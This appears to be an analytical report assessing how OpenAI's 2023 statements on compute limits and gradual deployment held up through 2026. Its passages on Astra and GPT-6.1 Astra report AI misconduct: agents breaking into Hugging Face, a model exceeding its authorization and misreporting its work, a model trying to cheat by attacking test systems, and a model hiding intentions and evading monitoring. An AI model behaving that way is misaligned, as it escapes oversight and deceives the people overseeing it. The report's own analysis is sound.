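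In November 2026, OpenAI published a measure of how well its models predict text, which showed steep improvement that year. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI attributed this mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to AI systems doing research. By OpenAI's own account, spending on compute helped speed up the creation of new models.

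In his April 2026 principles, Altman admitted that "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small" looks weird. He attributed this to OpenAI's belief in universal prosperity, arguing that for everyone to have access to powerful AI, somebody has to build the infrastructure and bring down its cost. This is a reasonable case for data centres that serve users, which the 2023 proposal would have allowed. But Altman doesn't address the worry that the same chips could train much stronger models, nor does he mention overhangs or a limit on growth there.

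### The return of the idea as pacing

The idea that developers might need to slow down together returned in the summer of 2026, usually called "pacing". In their June plan, Altman and Pachocki wrote that an international organisation should be able to coordinate action, "including slowing frontier development when needed", so that safety work and society could keep up. They said OpenAI had long believed in such an organisation, and the 2023 post on superintelligence supports this claim. But the first of their three goals for the company was to build an automated AI researcher, which would speed up development. They argued that OpenAI needs such systems to make enough progress on alignment.

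OpenAI's public policy agenda, published five days before the plan, was less ambitious. In it, OpenAI (2026) backed several state laws on AI safety and a comprehensive federal framework. It listed international bodies among "more ambitious ideas" for policymakers to begin considering, and did not mention limiting the growth of compute.

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its 1,171 signatories included Pachocki and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. They feared that AI systems able to do AI research could speed up progress so much that no one could understand or control the results. Since each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Altman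 used the same reasoning in 2023, but addressed it to other developers instead of a government. The signatories wanted the means to slow down if it ever became necessary, as Nolan (2026) put it in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the letter as companies, according to Semafor's *OpenAI, Anthropic back calls for US to pace tech development*. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, disagreed, writing that superintelligence should not be restricted to a few institutions. About a week earlier, OpenAI had discovered that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, which shook Altman. He said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to harden itself against the new capabilities, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows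 for safety slowdown* (2026) reported.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for slower AI development in a long essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (The Vanguard USA, 2026), quoting TechCrunch, reports that he wanted common safety standards and "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier". In *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Berkowitz (2026) reports that the four biggest AI developers all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

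Altman had now dropped both of his 2023 hedges, "at some point" and "may", and he was answering a competitor who had proposed limits of the kind he once had in mind. But agreeing on a slower pace is much harder than endorsing one. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, named competition, the profit motive and President Trump's opposition as obstacles, but noted that any of these companies could in theory slow development of its own models at any time. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, although OpenAI said it would not do so that year while it continued its safety work.

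Competition law is a less obvious obstacle, because companies that agree to improve their products more slowly may be acting as a cartel. Amodei said the US government would have to issue a narrow waiver. Someone has already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google for allegedly agreeing to reduce the quality of their products and improve them more slowly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. The newsletter suggests that the most important part of the accord of 29 September may be a sentence saying that the signatories "will meet regularly" to establish safety standards and best practices. If that sentence works as the waiver Amodei wanted, the companies could negotiate a limit on the growth of compute at those meetings, though the accord doesn't contain one.

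The difficulty with competition law partly excuses OpenAI for not having an agreement. It doesn't explain why the company made no visible attempt to get one, or to ask for a waiver, in the three years between its post on superintelligence and the summer of 2026.

### A proposed limit with a number attached

On 22 November OpenAI made its first proposal that could turn pacing into a rule. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) suggested that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and use this measure to inform shared safety standards.

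A language model reads text as a series of tokens (words or parts of words) and gives a probability to every possible next token. To calculate its log-perplexity, a developer takes the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that did come next, averages these over a long text that was not in the training data, and reverses the sign:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p(tokenᵢ | all earlier tokens)

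A lower score is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would score 0.69, using natural logarithms. Pachocki reported about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4 on OpenAI's main test set. If those scores also use natural logarithms, the models typically gave the right token probabilities of about 37 and 40 per cent. This seemingly small improvement came with a useful ability to reason step by step, which led to the later reasoning models. At about 0.76, OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects more such abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be.

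He proposed that developers commit to "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", which they would not cross until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. His example of a sufficient advance was a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. He did not say where the first limit should be.

A limit on perplexity would fix the main weakness of a limit on compute. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who called perplexity "directionally much better than just compute", because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. A developer that found a way to train the same model with a quarter of the compute could advance much further within Altman's 2023 limit on compute, but no further within Pachocki's limit on perplexity.

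Mint's *Explained* sets out several weaknesses that Pachocki listed himself. Developers test on different texts, so their scores aren't comparable. Chain-of-thought reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity. Nobody knows the lowest score a perfect predictor could reach, and near that floor a small improvement may come with a large increase in intelligence. The weakness involving reasoning seems the most serious for a limit, because a developer could keep its base model just short of the limit and still make it more capable through reinforcement learning. Pachocki's "other measurements" would have to detect those gains. OpenAI also takes its test texts from its own internal code, so outsiders can't check its published scores.

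Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that Altman called the post the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while and connected it to the companies' pledge in the White House accord to develop common standards. On 30 November he and Brockman built on it in the essay *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued that even a perfectly aligned system might escape human control if it were far beyond human understanding. They concluded that there should be limits on how far superintelligence exceeds people, and that these limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that they called perplexity OpenAI's closest approximation of a model's IQ. They also complained that OpenAI makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals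 follow comparable standards.

Amodei published a competing proposal a few hours earlier. He wanted a law that would let public agencies or licensed third parties block the training or deployment of a model. The law would also make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, which compares the two proposals, says the main difference is that developers would decide by agreement under OpenAI's, while decisions would be governed by law under Anthropic's.

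| Proposal | What it would restrict | Form | Who would impose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, February 2023 | Compute used to create models | A maximum rate of growth | Leading developers, by agreement |
| OpenAI, May 2023 | Capability of the strongest models | A maximum rate of growth per year | Developers, backed by a new international body |
| Pachocki, November 2026 | Perplexity, with other measurements | A ceiling that rises when monitoring improves | Developers, by common commitment |
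| Amodei, November 2026 | Training, deployment and use of new models to build the next ones | Power to block, and a wait of 60 to 90 days | Governments, by law |

Pachocki's ceiling differs from both of the 2023 ideas because time alone would not lift it. Under a limit on growth, a developer that waits long enough may train a model of any size, whether or not safety research has advanced. With a ceiling tied to monitoring, the wait could last years or hardly any time, depending on how quickly monitoring improves. The ceiling is better suited to keeping capability from advancing faster than safety. But the agreement would depend on whether monitoring had improved enough, and every developer would have a commercial interest in finding that it had.

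No other developer is known to have accepted OpenAI's limits, although Amodei welcomed perplexity as a step towards a common measure. Some developers have briefly slowed down on their own. OpenAI twice paused training in 2026, and Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). Such pauses do set a developer back, but they don't bind anyone else, and the developer can make up for a few weeks' delay with a larger run later.

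### Government insight into large training runs

Altman also wanted major governments to have insight into training runs above a certain scale, which he did not specify. This required no agreement between competitors, and governments acted on it much sooner.

Eight months after the essay, on 30 October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order on AI that set the threshold the essay had left unspecified. Developers had to report to the US government on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if they trained it mainly on biological sequences. They had to describe their current and planned training, how they protected the training process and the finished model from theft, and how the model had performed in red-team tests. Since the order covered planned runs, officials could learn about a model before it was trained. These reporting requirements were very close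 to what Altman had called important.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Epoch estimates that training GPT-4 took a fifth of the compute that would have required a report, and that training Grok 4 took five times that threshold. But Grok 4 came out six months after the reporting requirement ended.

The European Union now has the nearest equivalent. Under its AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission of a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the American figure. The developer must do this within two weeks of reaching the threshold or knowing that it will, so the notice can be due before training ends. The Commission can also request technical documents that include the compute used. These duties have applied since August 2025.

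California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning, but doesn't require developers to announce training runs. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, tell the state about serious safety incidents, and send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also focuses on safety plans and incidents. The states will learn about dangers that a developer has identified, but may not learn that a very large run is under way.

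In its policy agenda, OpenAI says it supports both laws and a similar one in Illinois, SB 315. It also asks Congress to require the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate the most capable models and monitor progress towards AI that improves itself. OpenAI already has voluntary agreements with CAISI and its British counterpart. OpenAI also wants a comprehensive federal framework to override state laws on the same risks, which could give governments more insight or less, depending on what Congress passes.

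OpenAI now wants governments to monitor what models can do and how much of AI research is automated, more than how much compute a training run uses. The change makes sense if compute is becoming a less reliable indicator of danger, as the comparison of GPT-5 with GPT-4.5 suggests. But a government can anticipate a large run from the chips and electricity it needs, before there is a model to evaluate, so requiring developers to report planned runs would still give it earlier warning than testing finished models.

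### The outcome for these statements

OpenAI revived the idea of a limit in 2026 after leaving it unused for three years, but has not adopted one. The new version would restrict capability instead of compute. OpenAI has not broken a promise, because Altman had only given an opinion. From September 2026, though, OpenAI could no longer say that the time for a limit had not come, because Altman had said publicly that developers needed to pace the frontier. OpenAI can fairly be criticized for acquiring compute as fast as it could in the years before that, with no sign that it was seeking the agreement it had described.

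The statement on government insight became policy in altered form, mainly through governments. The United States had a closely matching policy for less than fifteen months, and Europe has one now. OpenAI's support for reporting laws is consistent with what Altman wrote, and there is no public evidence that OpenAI has hidden a large training run from a government entitled to know about it.

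## Checking the statements on gradual deployment

OpenAI can release its models gradually on its own, whereas a limit on compute needs the agreement of competitors. It has repeated this part of the essay more often than any other. Altman made three statements about gradual release: OpenAI wanted to release successively stronger systems and learn from them, it was becoming "increasingly cautious", and it would change its plans if the balance of benefits and harms from releasing models shifted.

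### What "gradual" can mean

Altman's case for gradual deployment depends on starting with weak systems, whose failures do little damage. A developer can learn from those failures before it builds anything stronger. If every step is small enough, the developer never has to get a very dangerous system right on the first attempt.

Altman also wanted to release models because he thought that more use of AI would generally do good, and that wide access would spread power and bring more people's ideas into the field.

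A developer can be gradual in how much stronger each model is than the last, in how long it waits between releases, and in how many people get access at each stage. If a company's best model improves steadily, releasing a new version every two years instead of every three months gives people more time to adapt but makes each step eight times as large. The company can have both small steps and long waits only if it also slows down its research. Access is easier to adjust, since a company can let a few hundred testers use a model for months before everybody else gets it.

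The essay favours small steps and wide access. Altman's only statement about waiting was that people and institutions need time. OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety*, published in April 2023, made this sound like a requirement, saying that society "must have time to update and adjust to increasingly capable AI". OpenAI did not say how much time.

### Waiting for society and preparing for a jump

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, pointed out in 2023 that the argument for gradual deployment doesn't support the speed at which OpenAI was moving. A developer who took it seriously would release a model, wait until society had adapted and alignment researchers had learned all they could from it, and only then release the next. Alexander thought nobody believed that society had adapted even partially to ChatGPT or the Bing chatbot, yet OpenAI was about to release GPT-4. He wrote that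 OpenAI was gradual only in the sense that it didn't do lots of research in secret and then release it all at once.

Taken literally, his standard is too strict. Society arguably hasn't fully adapted to the smartphone, and researchers will never learn everything from a model. But it is hard to reject a weaker standard, that a developer that justifies its releases by what people learn from them should wait long enough for people to learn something and should be able to say what they learned.

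Alexander had not asked OpenAI for its reasons, so he reconstructed them from debates he had heard. One argument is that alignment researchers learn more from strong systems than from weak ones, so a careful developer that is two years ahead should keep its lead for now and use it later, when dangerous systems are close. Another, which resembles Altman's note on unused computing power, is that research done now uses up the easy improvements in methods, so later progress depends on hardware, which grows slowly and visibly. A third is that a frightening but limited accident would make governments and companies take the danger seriously, and that this would be better five years before the most dangerous systems arrive than five months before.

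He doubted all of this. Leads had not lasted, because several companies had comparable language models within months of OpenAI's. The alignment researchers he spoke to said they already had enough work to do on existing models. The plan also depends on companies that hurry now behaving responsibly when the stakes are higher.

The events of 2026 make the argument about accidents look stronger. The Hugging Face break-in that July led OpenAI to pause some of its training, and by September Altman was endorsing a slower pace. But the break-in happened during an internal evaluation, so it doesn't show that developers need to release models to the public to get such a warning.

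Soares raised a different objection in *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"*. He expected sharp changes in the future whether or not developers had released weak systems beforehand. If he is right, gradual deployment doesn't help much. He also suspected that the argument for it was a rationalisation for continuing enjoyable work on stronger models, and he pointed out that developers can learn from the systems they already have by studying their internal workings.

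Altman acknowledged in the essay that even if the transition starts slowly, he expected it to "happen pretty quickly in the final stages". If he is right, gradual deployment will be least effective at the end, when the most is at stake.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's best answer is in *How we think about safety and alignment*, a statement from early 2025. The company used to imagine AGI as a single moment when AI systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. A developer who expects such a moment can only practise for it, and has reason to treat weak systems with more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI did this in 2019, when it at first declined to release its text generator GPT-2 in full. By 2025 it saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On this view, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, so deployment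 "aids rather than opposes safety".

This doesn't refute Soares, because it assumes the steady progress that he doubts. OpenAI's experience with its model for long tasks provides better support. After its staff ran into failures, OpenAI concluded in July 2026 that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. That is a good reason to think a developer can't learn everything it needs from tests before use. But it supports limited, closely watched use rather than wide release, because OpenAI found the problems without the public's help.

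In the 2025 statement, OpenAI also described what it might do if a model's risks became unacceptable even given its benefits. It would probably test the model in secure settings. It might then limit access to trusted users, or release tools and technologies the model had developed without releasing the model itself. This was more specific than anything in the essay, where Altman said plans would change but not how.

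thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, agreed with iterative deployment for the time being, subject to proper precautions, but only if developers also use it to learn when they should stop. He expected abrupt changes at which existing safety methods stop working, possibly just as models become capable enough for such failures to be dangerous. He also distinguished closed deployment, in which the developer can still switch the model off, from open deployment, in which anyone can download it. A developer can responsibly move faster with closed deployment because it has better options if something goes wrong.

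His most damaging point is that a release meant to give society time to adapt may shorten that time. ChatGPT greatly increased spending on language models and interest in them, and a company that releases each model as soon as it is ready encourages others to do the same. OpenAI's statement covers what people learn from a released model, but not how much the release speeds up the next one.

The statement also revived an argument about GPT-2. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history. He argued that the post subtly tipped OpenAI towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. The wording doesn't go that far, since OpenAI also wrote that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise. But his worry about the direction was reasonable. OpenAI attributed its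 earlier caution to a mistaken view, but the fact that GPT-2 turned out to be harmless doesn't show that the caution was wrong. As thezvi noted, nobody knew in 2019 what the model's effects would be, and releasing it in stages was a way to find out.

In his principles of April 2026, Altman called the worry about GPT-2 "misplaced" in retrospect, but said it led OpenAI to discover iterative deployment, "one of the most important things we've figured out". He described this as a "long-held strategy" and kept the essay's reasoning, including the idea that society and technology need time to co-evolve. He also expanded the strategy from giving society time to adapt to helping it adapt. As models get better at hacking, for instance, he wanted defenders to use them quickly to secure open-source software and critical infrastructure. This partly answers Alexander, but it requires people to act on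 what they learn, and they may need longer to repair their software than OpenAI needs to build its next model.

Altman did not repeat the promise to change plans for deployment. The closest he came was saying, without committing to it, that he could imagine periods in which OpenAI would "trade off some empowerment for more resilience". By "empowerment" he meant giving people wide use of AI.

### The conditions for releasing a model

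The essay has no procedure for deciding when a model is ready, and the Preparedness Framework supplies one. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model before release and sends the results to its Safety Advisory Group. If the group finds that a model has reached the High threshold, staff must write a second report explaining how the model could lead to severe harm, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more testing, or propose stronger safeguards or narrower access, but OpenAI's leadership makes the decision.

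Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The framework requires no special safeguards for a model below High in every category. The group must also try to keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible.

Nothing in this procedure refers to the previous release. OpenAI does not have to show that people have adapted to its last model or that the company has learned anything from it, and there is no minimum time between releases. The framework tests whether a model is too dangerous to release, not whether the transition is gradual.

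The Preparedness Framework also covers only some of the risks that Altman said might make OpenAI change its plans. His examples were releases that empower malicious people, cause social and economic disruption, or accelerate an unsafe race. The framework addresses malicious people and models that cause harm by themselves. But it tracks only harms that are immediate or impossible to remedy, which leaves out most social and economic disruption. The revision that added this limit also moved persuasion, one of the original four categories, out of the framework and into OpenAI's rules on how people may use its products.

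The framework lets OpenAI join an unsafe race under certain conditions. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

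One reasonable argument for this clause is that OpenAI protects few people by refusing help that a criminal can already get from another company's model. The conditions are also fairly demanding, especially the public acknowledgement. But being more protective than a company with almost no safeguards isn't hard, and OpenAI itself would judge whether overall risk had risen. In 2023 Altman treated a race as a reason for OpenAI to change its release plans, evidently towards more caution, whereas this clause lets OpenAI be less cautious because another company has been reckless.

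There is no public sign that OpenAI has used the clause. It may not always need to, because under the framework the Safety Advisory Group is also supposed to consider the "baseline risk from other deployments" when it makes ordinary decisions on safeguards, and OpenAI is not required to tell the public when this happens.

### Releases from GPT-4 to GPT-5

GPT-4 is the best early example of the strategy. OpenAI tested and improved the model for more than six months before release, so it must have had a version by the middle of September 2022, before it released ChatGPT. OpenAI released the weaker system first while holding back the stronger one, as the essay recommends.

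The public did not get six months to adjust, however. OpenAI released GPT-4 three and a half months after ChatGPT. Microsoft confirmed the same day that its Bing chatbot had already been running on an early version of GPT-4 for five weeks.

GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was a smaller step in ability but expanded access more, since OpenAI also offered it to people who didn't pay. OpenAI said that outside testing lasted several months. That is hard to reconcile with reports, mentioned by The Decoder in 2025, that the company had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Both may be true, because testers can spend months with early versions and still have very little time with the final one. Even so, shortening reviews as models become more capable doesn't fit well with growing caution.

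The table lists some of OpenAI's main releases. The choice is partly arbitrary, and it leaves out many smaller updates.

| Model | Release | Months since the previous one listed |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | November 2022 | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 14 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 7 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | 6 |
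| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 7 |

After the long gap that followed GPT-4, no gap between releases exceeds seven months, though the gaps have not shrunk steadily. Among whole-number versions, GPT-5 came 29 months after GPT-4, and GPT-6 came 13 months after GPT-5. OpenAI confirmed the general trend toward faster releases in the 2025 framework, writing that it could "develop and deploy better models more often than ever". It gave this as a reason to rely more on automated tests, which can keep up with a faster schedule.

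How good this record looks depends on whether one wants small steps or enough time for society to adapt. Frequent releases keep the steps smaller than they would otherwise be, and OpenAI has given very large numbers of people direct experience of what its models can do. By Alexander's standard it has done badly, because it sped up its schedule when its methods allowed rather than when society had caught up. OpenAI can reply that longer waits would have meant larger jumps, but that is true only if its research had continued at the same speed.

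### The release of GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. It compared this with June 2025, when it had announced extra safeguards in advance as its models approached the High threshold in biology. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating, its first for any model, in *Path to Astra* (2026), and it released Astra two days later. In OpenAI's tests, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

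OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks to strengthen its protections. It reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests where people try to trick a model into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, OpenAI gave the models very hard tasks and a tempting way to cheat by attacking the systems around them. Sol tried to cheat this way in 56 per cent of cases, and Astra never did.

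OpenAI also restricted access to some of Astra's capabilities. A small group of testers got its most advanced cybersecurity capabilities, and OpenAI planned to extend them to more defenders later. Everyone else was to get a version with those capabilities blocked. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted the block would also prevent some legitimate work on fixing vulnerabilities. This matches Altman's prediction in the essay of "more caution than many users would like".

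But this was still a wide release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) introduced Astra as "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed". The size of the step is also a problem for the strategy, because the framework defines Critical capabilities as those that bring a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent". If OpenAI applied that definition correctly, earlier releases can have taught people only a limited amount about dealing with Astra. OpenAI released Astra seven months after the first model it had treated as High in cybersecurity, and 27 days after the first warning of a Critical rating.

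One of OpenAI's findings partly supports both sides of the argument. The company reported that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol does and is less likely to reveal incriminating intentions there. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. A safety method was becoming less effective as models became more capable, as thezvi had warned. OpenAI could see this partly because it had an earlier, similar model for comparison. It took the trend seriously but still released Astra, arguing that the model was better aligned overall. It also added monitoring to all outside use of Astra with tools.

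OpenAI also hadn't finished the rules for this situation. In April 2025 it wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. ailabwatch observed then that OpenAI hadn't yet worked out how it would respond to such models. When it released Astra, OpenAI had announced a revision but not published one. It wrote new security requirements in August and judged Astra safe enough under the old framework. OpenAI didn't break a promise, because it had said only that it expected to update the framework, but it was making up part of the procedure as it went.

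### The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but said on 28 September that it would not. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization". It also fell short in how it reported its work to users. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, but Jain described a trade-off between a lazy model, which gives up at the first obstacle, and a persistent one, which may go beyond what the user allowed.

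This is good evidence that OpenAI's safety standards can stop a release. The company made the announcement the day before its annual developers' conference, when it would normally want something new to show. But a model that exceeds its instructions and then describes its work badly is also a poor product, so OpenAI had commercial as well as safety reasons to stop the release.

The decision didn't interrupt other releases either. GPT-6 Astra remained available. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports that OpenAI had introduced GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before, and that a spokesperson said more models would follow soon. In *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, Hale (2026) expected GPT-6.1 to be delayed rather than cancelled.

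### Whether OpenAI changed its plans

Altman promised that OpenAI would "significantly change" its plans if the balance of good and harm shifted. OpenAI has never announced such a shift, but in cybersecurity it acted as though one had happened by withholding from most customers a capability it would once have been glad to sell them.

Giving trusted users access was a real change to how OpenAI released one model, but a smaller change to its plans, because it had listed that option in early 2025. Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra changed the plans even less. The framework has allowed OpenAI to refuse to release a model since 2023, so it was applying an existing rule to one product, not changing its strategy.

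The best evidence for a change of plan came on 18 November, when OpenAI wrote that it was "pacing the development and release of our models". It said that its new requirements, such as safety cases and stronger evidence of aligned behaviour during training, "slow the pace of model releases". The change applies to future models in general and gives up some speed for safety. Longer waits between releases need not make each step larger, because OpenAI says it is slowing development too.

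Together, the two Astra decisions and the November policy partly fulfil the promise. OpenAI still releases successively stronger models to the public as soon as it considers them safe enough, as it planned to in 2023. It has not restricted new frontier models to trusted users for a fixed period, or committed to releasing nothing stronger until some outside condition is met, either of which would clearly be a significant change. Someone who thinks that a Critical model plainly shifted the balance can fairly say that OpenAI should have done more. But OpenAI did make some changes, and it would have broken the promise only if it had made none.

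### Harm before release

A gradual release schedule controls only what reaches the public. Even a perfectly gradual one would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in or the unauthorised actions by the model for long tasks, at least one of which had effects outside the company.

OpenAI took its experience with the model for long tasks as proof of the value of iterative deployment, because limited internal use had revealed the failures before the company expanded access. This applies the idea too broadly. Altman argued in 2023 that society learns and adapts, which it can't do with a model it doesn't know about. OpenAI describes sensible testing in stages, which protects the public from surprises on the day of release but doesn't let them prepare for anything that goes wrong earlier.

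Slower releases may even make this problem worse. If OpenAI holds a model back while its staff use it to build the next one, the gap widens between what the company has and what everyone else has experienced. Gradual deployment was supposed to avoid this kind of secret progress followed by a sudden step. OpenAI has recognised at least part of the danger. In August 2026 it wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", and it now requires monitoring and a safety review before employees use a new model for practical work. These measures control what a model can do inside the company, but outsiders can't learn from them how far ahead OpenAI is.

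### The outcomes for these statements

OpenAI was already releasing successively stronger systems when Altman wrote "Planning for AGI and Beyond", and it has kept to that strategy, with fairly frequent releases and wide access. It has not adopted the slower version that Alexander thought the argument required, and no OpenAI policy requires it to delay a release until society has adapted to the previous one.

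The claim that OpenAI was becoming increasingly cautious was plausible in February 2023, when the company had been testing GPT-4 for months. OpenAI repeated it that December in the beta framework. The claim is harder to defend for 2024 and the first half of 2025, when reports of shorter testing accumulated and OpenAI dropped its clause on audits. Caution clearly returned after July 2026, when OpenAI paused training, restricted one release and cancelled another, so in this report's terms the claim was revived. However, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team that July, which the company disputes. OpenAI's safeguards are much stronger than in 2023, but so are its models, and Altman never said whether he meant caution in absolute terms or in proportion to the danger.

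OpenAI adopted, in altered form, its promise to significantly change its deployment plans if the balance between benefits and harms shifted. It changed its plans for one dangerous capability and later slowed its releases in general, but it never declared that the balance had shifted. It has no procedure for detecting a shift caused by social disruption or a race between developers.

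## Judging whether critics used the essay fairly

OpenAI only just kept the one promise in the essay that had a date, and it partly fulfilled its conditional promise about deployment, so critics who say it broke the essay's promises are probably wrong. But most critics have made a different claim, which needs different evidence.

### Three charges

The complaints about the essay amount to breach, inconsistency or evasion.

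| Charge | What a critic has to show | How OpenAI could answer |
|---|---|---|
| Breach: OpenAI broke a promise | It said it would do a definite thing, the date or condition arrived, and it didn't do it | It only gave an opinion, or the condition hasn't arrived |
| Inconsistency: OpenAI acted against its stated beliefs | The belief, quoted with its qualifications, and conduct that doesn't fit it | It changed its mind, or circumstances changed |
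| Evasion: OpenAI worded the essay so that it could not break anything in it | It could have been more definite and chose not to, so as to avoid blame later | It was honestly uncertain |

Breach is the most serious charge and the easiest to check. Inconsistency depends on timing, because people change their minds. A company's actions a month after it states an opinion are better evidence of whether it was sincere than its actions three years later. Evasion requires evidence of intention, which outsiders rarely have. Without that evidence, a critic can still argue that OpenAI got credit for statements that didn't require it to give anything up.

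Critics can't fairly accuse OpenAI of both breaking a statement and wording it so evasively that nothing could break it. If no conduct could violate the sentence on review before training, for example, then OpenAI hasn't violated it.

### The pause letter

The best-known use of the essay is in *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The letter came out 26 days after the essay and eight days after the release of GPT-4. It called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't agree quickly. It eventually gathered more than 31,000 signatures. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff wrote the letter in consultation with experts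 such as the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the other signatories had no part in writing it.

"Pause Giant AI Experiments" quotes Altman's full sentence on independent review before training and a limit on the growth of compute. Just before making its demand, it replies, "We agree. That point is now."

Altman had left open when a review should happen. The critics accepted his statement and added that the time had come, which is an ordinary way to argue. They didn't write that OpenAI had promised a review, or that it had trained a model without one it owed. OpenAI could stand by its own sentence and still deny that the time had come.

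The letter quoted Altman accurately and kept both of his hedges, "at some point" and "may". It called the passage a statement, not a pledge. Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023) reprinted the passage a week later, so people who learned of the letter there could see the hedges too.

The letter leaves out the sentences on either side of the one it quotes, but these would mostly have helped its case. In the sentence before, Altman supports audits before release without the qualifier "at some point", and the letter also proposes safety protocols audited by outside experts. The sentences after, on public standards for stopping a training run and on government insight into large runs, also fit the letter's call for more oversight.

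The letter's more important omission is Altman's argument for steady deployment, along with his warning that delay might let unused computing power pile up. Someone who read only the letter could think OpenAI was partway to endorsing a pause, when much of the essay favored continuing. "We agree" made the agreement sound wider than it was, although a one-page letter doesn't have to set out the other side's case.

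"Pause Giant AI Experiments" also demands more than the passage it quotes supports. A reviewer can approve a training run, and a limit on growth still allows growth, but the letter called for training above a certain level to stop. Its argument needs the unstated premise that developers shouldn't train stronger models until there were reviewers and agreed limits, which didn't exist yet. That is a reasonable position, and the letter did ask developers to spend the six months writing shared protocols.

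"Pause Giant AI Experiments" gave weaker evidence that the time for outside review had come. It said that the labs were in an "out-of-control race", that AI systems were becoming competitive with people at general tasks, and that not even their creators could understand or reliably control them. Nearly all of this was equally true in February, when Altman wrote that such review might be important "at some point". The main new event was the release of GPT-4, which he already knew about, so OpenAI could reasonably say that outside review was still premature.

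In the FAQ, nine days after the letter, the institute went further, saying it believed the leading labs "themselves would like a pause" but might feel competitive pressure to continue. The essay doesn't support this. Altman expected that coordinating to slow down would likely be important at critical junctures, but that doesn't mean he wanted to stop in March 2023.

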